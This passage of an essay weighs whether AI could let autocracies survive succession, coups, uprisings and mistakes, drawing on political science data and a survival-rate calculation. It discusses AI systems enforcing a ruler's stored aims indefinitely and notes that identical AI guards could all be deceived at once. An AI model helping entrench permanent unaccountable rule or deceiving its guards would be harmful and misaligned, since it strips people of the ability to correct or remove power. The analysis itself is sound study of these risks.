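Capable hacking software could increase that kind of income without wider economic success. An AI industry might eventually provide much more, as in Hadshar's comparison with oil states. Yet money from abroad is also a weakness, because oil has to reach a buyer and a data centre needs chips that most autocracies can't make.

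### Leaders who die

Every current dictator will die, and Kotkin argues that the survival of authoritarian regimes is most uncertain during "inescapable successions". The historical record supports this argument less than one might expect. In the data of Djuve and colleagues, a leader's natural death is the rarest cause of regime breakdown. Monarchies, which have a rule for succession, had about a 2% chance of ending in any year, according to Geddes and colleagues.

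A regime can survive its founder and still fall later, as Syria's did. Hafez al-Assad groomed his eldest son to succeed him, but the son died in a car accident in 1994. Assad then recalled his younger son Bashar, a doctor training in London, and spent his last years eliminating Bashar's potential challengers. Bashar took over in July 2000 and ruled until rebels drove him out in December 2024.

A succession can also greatly change life under a regime without ending it. The Communist Party stayed in power after Stalin, but his successors released most of the prisoners in the labour camps.

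AI could help a dying ruler hand over power by watching his heirs' rivals, but it could also make the handover more dangerous if an automated army obeyed one person's commands. The ruler would have to arrange for someone to inherit that authority. A named heir who could take command of the machines at once would have a reason not to wait for the ruler to die. Without a named heir, several people might try to take control of them when he died. Political scientists call the older version of this dilemma the crown-prince problem, in which the generals are human and an impatient heir has to persuade many people to back him.

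### The case that closed systems will last

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist and consultant, argues that AI may reverse the relation between openness and stability. In an article the Oman Observer reprinted as *Can democracy survive AI?*, he starts from his older "J-curve", which plots stability against openness and shows closed autocracies as fairly stable, half-open countries as the least stable, and mature democracies as stable. Djuve and colleagues similarly find that regimes at intermediate levels of democracy are more likely to break down, especially through coups and changes led by their own rulers.

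Bremmer expects AI to make both very closed and very open countries more fragile at first. Later, as the technology improves and a few actors come to control the best models, it could strengthen autocracies and weaken democracies until closed countries were the more stable ones. He thinks decentralised open-source models could prevent this, but that closed models are gaining ground. His argument is about relative stability, so if democracies became much more fragile, autocracies could be more stable than democracies without lasting longer than they do today.

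Bremmer's forecast differs from that of Carrozza and colleagues, who expect hybrid regimes to gain most from AI. Both could be right if rulers of hybrid regimes used AI to close their political systems and so moved out of the unstable middle of the curve. The number of autocracies would then rise before anyone could tell whether the new ones were more durable.

*The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, sets out the classic argument that totalitarian rule could become permanent. Caplan observed that Nazi Germany fell in war, while the Soviet Union and China grew milder after Stalin and Mao died and less committed leaders replaced them. Freer countries also showed leaders and citizens of totalitarian states what they were missing. Totalitarian rule would therefore be most secure if technology made succession easier to manage and a world government left no freer country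 for comparison. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI able to match people at all intellectual work would solve the problem of succession better than Caplan had in mind. People die and change their minds, but software can store a detailed account of a ruler's aims in many places and correct copying errors. AI systems could consult this account and run an institution devoted to those aims. If the institution also had enough military and economic power to defeat any challenger, they think it could last for millions of years.

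This argument is about what is technically possible, and it is stronger than it may sound because computers already preserve information almost perfectly and the ruler does not need to live longer. But it requires that no rival survive and that AI systems apply the stored aims faithfully to situations the ruler never imagined, which depends on solving the alignment problem. If every AI guard ran the same model, an attacker who found a way to deceive one could deceive them all, and keeping the copies identical would preserve this flaw as well as the ruler's aims.

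### Rulers who make mistakes

Dictators often lose power by miscalculating. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and found that deliberate choices by rulers may explain up to about a third of them. In more than two thirds, the evidence suggested that rulers trying to prevent democracy had made mistakes that weakened their hold on power.

An AI adviser of the kind Amodei imagines might prevent some of these mistakes. A ruler who listens only to flattering subordinates might learn from it that his army is unpaid or that he will lose an election he expects to win. But he would have to believe it, and repression degrades the data it learns from. Advice can also fail because his opponents have advisers too. If both sides can work out that a planned arrest would set off a revolt, the ruler may avoid it, and the opposition will look for another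 way to provoke a revolt.

An AI adviser that was right more often would probably keep a dictator in office longer. But to keep his regime in power forever, the AI would have to prevent every fatal mistake by him and all his successors, including mistakes about the AI itself.

Kotkin gives another reason to doubt that rulers can settle down safely. He describes authoritarian regimes as outwardly strong but prone to "sudden runs on their political banks", when disunity the regime had hidden becomes visible. AI might help a regime hide disunity better and detect it earlier. But it might also speed up a run, since officials who all use the same software could discover at the same moment that it had stopped working.

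He also gives AI a smaller role in keeping people obedient than the lock-in writers do. The more jobs, housing, school places and exit visas a state controls, the harder it is for people to refuse to praise it. He thinks this control gives regimes more power in some ways than their police do, and it does not require advanced surveillance. Autocracies that already have it may therefore gain less from AI than those that do not.

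### Lasting longer and lasting forever

The argument that AI would make autocracies harder to remove relies partly on existing tools and partly on future AI that could replace soldiers, officials and the people who maintain the machines. The table separates the two for each way an autocracy can lose power. The effects in the middle column are only plausible, because nobody has yet shown that AI has kept a regime in power longer.

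| Way an autocracy ends | What AI available in 2026 could do | What would need far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | Watch officers' messages and meetings | Replace officers and the engineers who run the software |
| Uprising | Find organisers and censor calls to protest | Suppress a vast crowd without human forces |
| Negotiated exit | Make a ruler more confident of holding on | Let him rule without a party or army that wants a deal |
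| Defeat in war | Speed up intelligence and the choice of targets | Give one state a lasting lead over all its rivals |
| Succession | Watch the heirs and their supporters | Enforce a dead ruler's aims through machines |
| Economic failure | Help to steal money and collect taxes | Produce wealth without needing most workers |

Svolik's figures allow a rough estimate of what the less demanding effects could achieve. If AI stopped every removal by insiders and every uprising, which is much more than anyone has shown it can do, and the other dangers stayed the same, 66 of his 303 removals would remain. The yearly risk of removal would fall to a little over a fifth of its previous level, and the average time before somebody forced a ruler out would be about 4.6 times as long. Geddes and colleagues put the average time to a leader's removal at about seven years in one data set, which would become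 about 32 years, long enough for many rulers to die in office first. The gain would be smaller if plotters who could no longer stage a coup turned to assassination or foreign help.

For regimes, let h be the chance of ending in any one year. If h stays constant, the number of years after which half of regimes have ended is

ln 0.5 / ln(1 − h).

The 14-year median in the data of Geddes and colleagues corresponds to a yearly risk of about 4.8%. Halving that risk would raise the median to about 28 years, and cutting it to a tenth would raise it to about 144. An even chance of lasting a thousand years would require a yearly risk of about 0.07%, 70 times lower than the historical figure, and an even chance of lasting a million years would require it to be 70,000 times lower. Closing most of the routes by which a regime can fall helps less over longer periods, because even a rare kind of failure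 has time to happen.

It would take a long time to confirm such a low risk from experience. If no regime ends during N regime-years (a regime-year is one regime observed for one year), the highest yearly risk still reasonably consistent with the evidence is about 3/N. To rule out a risk above 0.07%, researchers would need about 4,300 regime-years without a breakdown, nearly as many as the 4,587 country-years in the whole data set that Geddes and colleagues compiled. Even if all 92 autocracies in V-Dem's latest count adopted the same AI tools tomorrow, all their regimes would have to survive for 47 years to provide that evidence. Researchers could find evidence much sooner that AI made regimes last 50% longer or twice as long, because they could compare breakdowns in countries with and without the tools.
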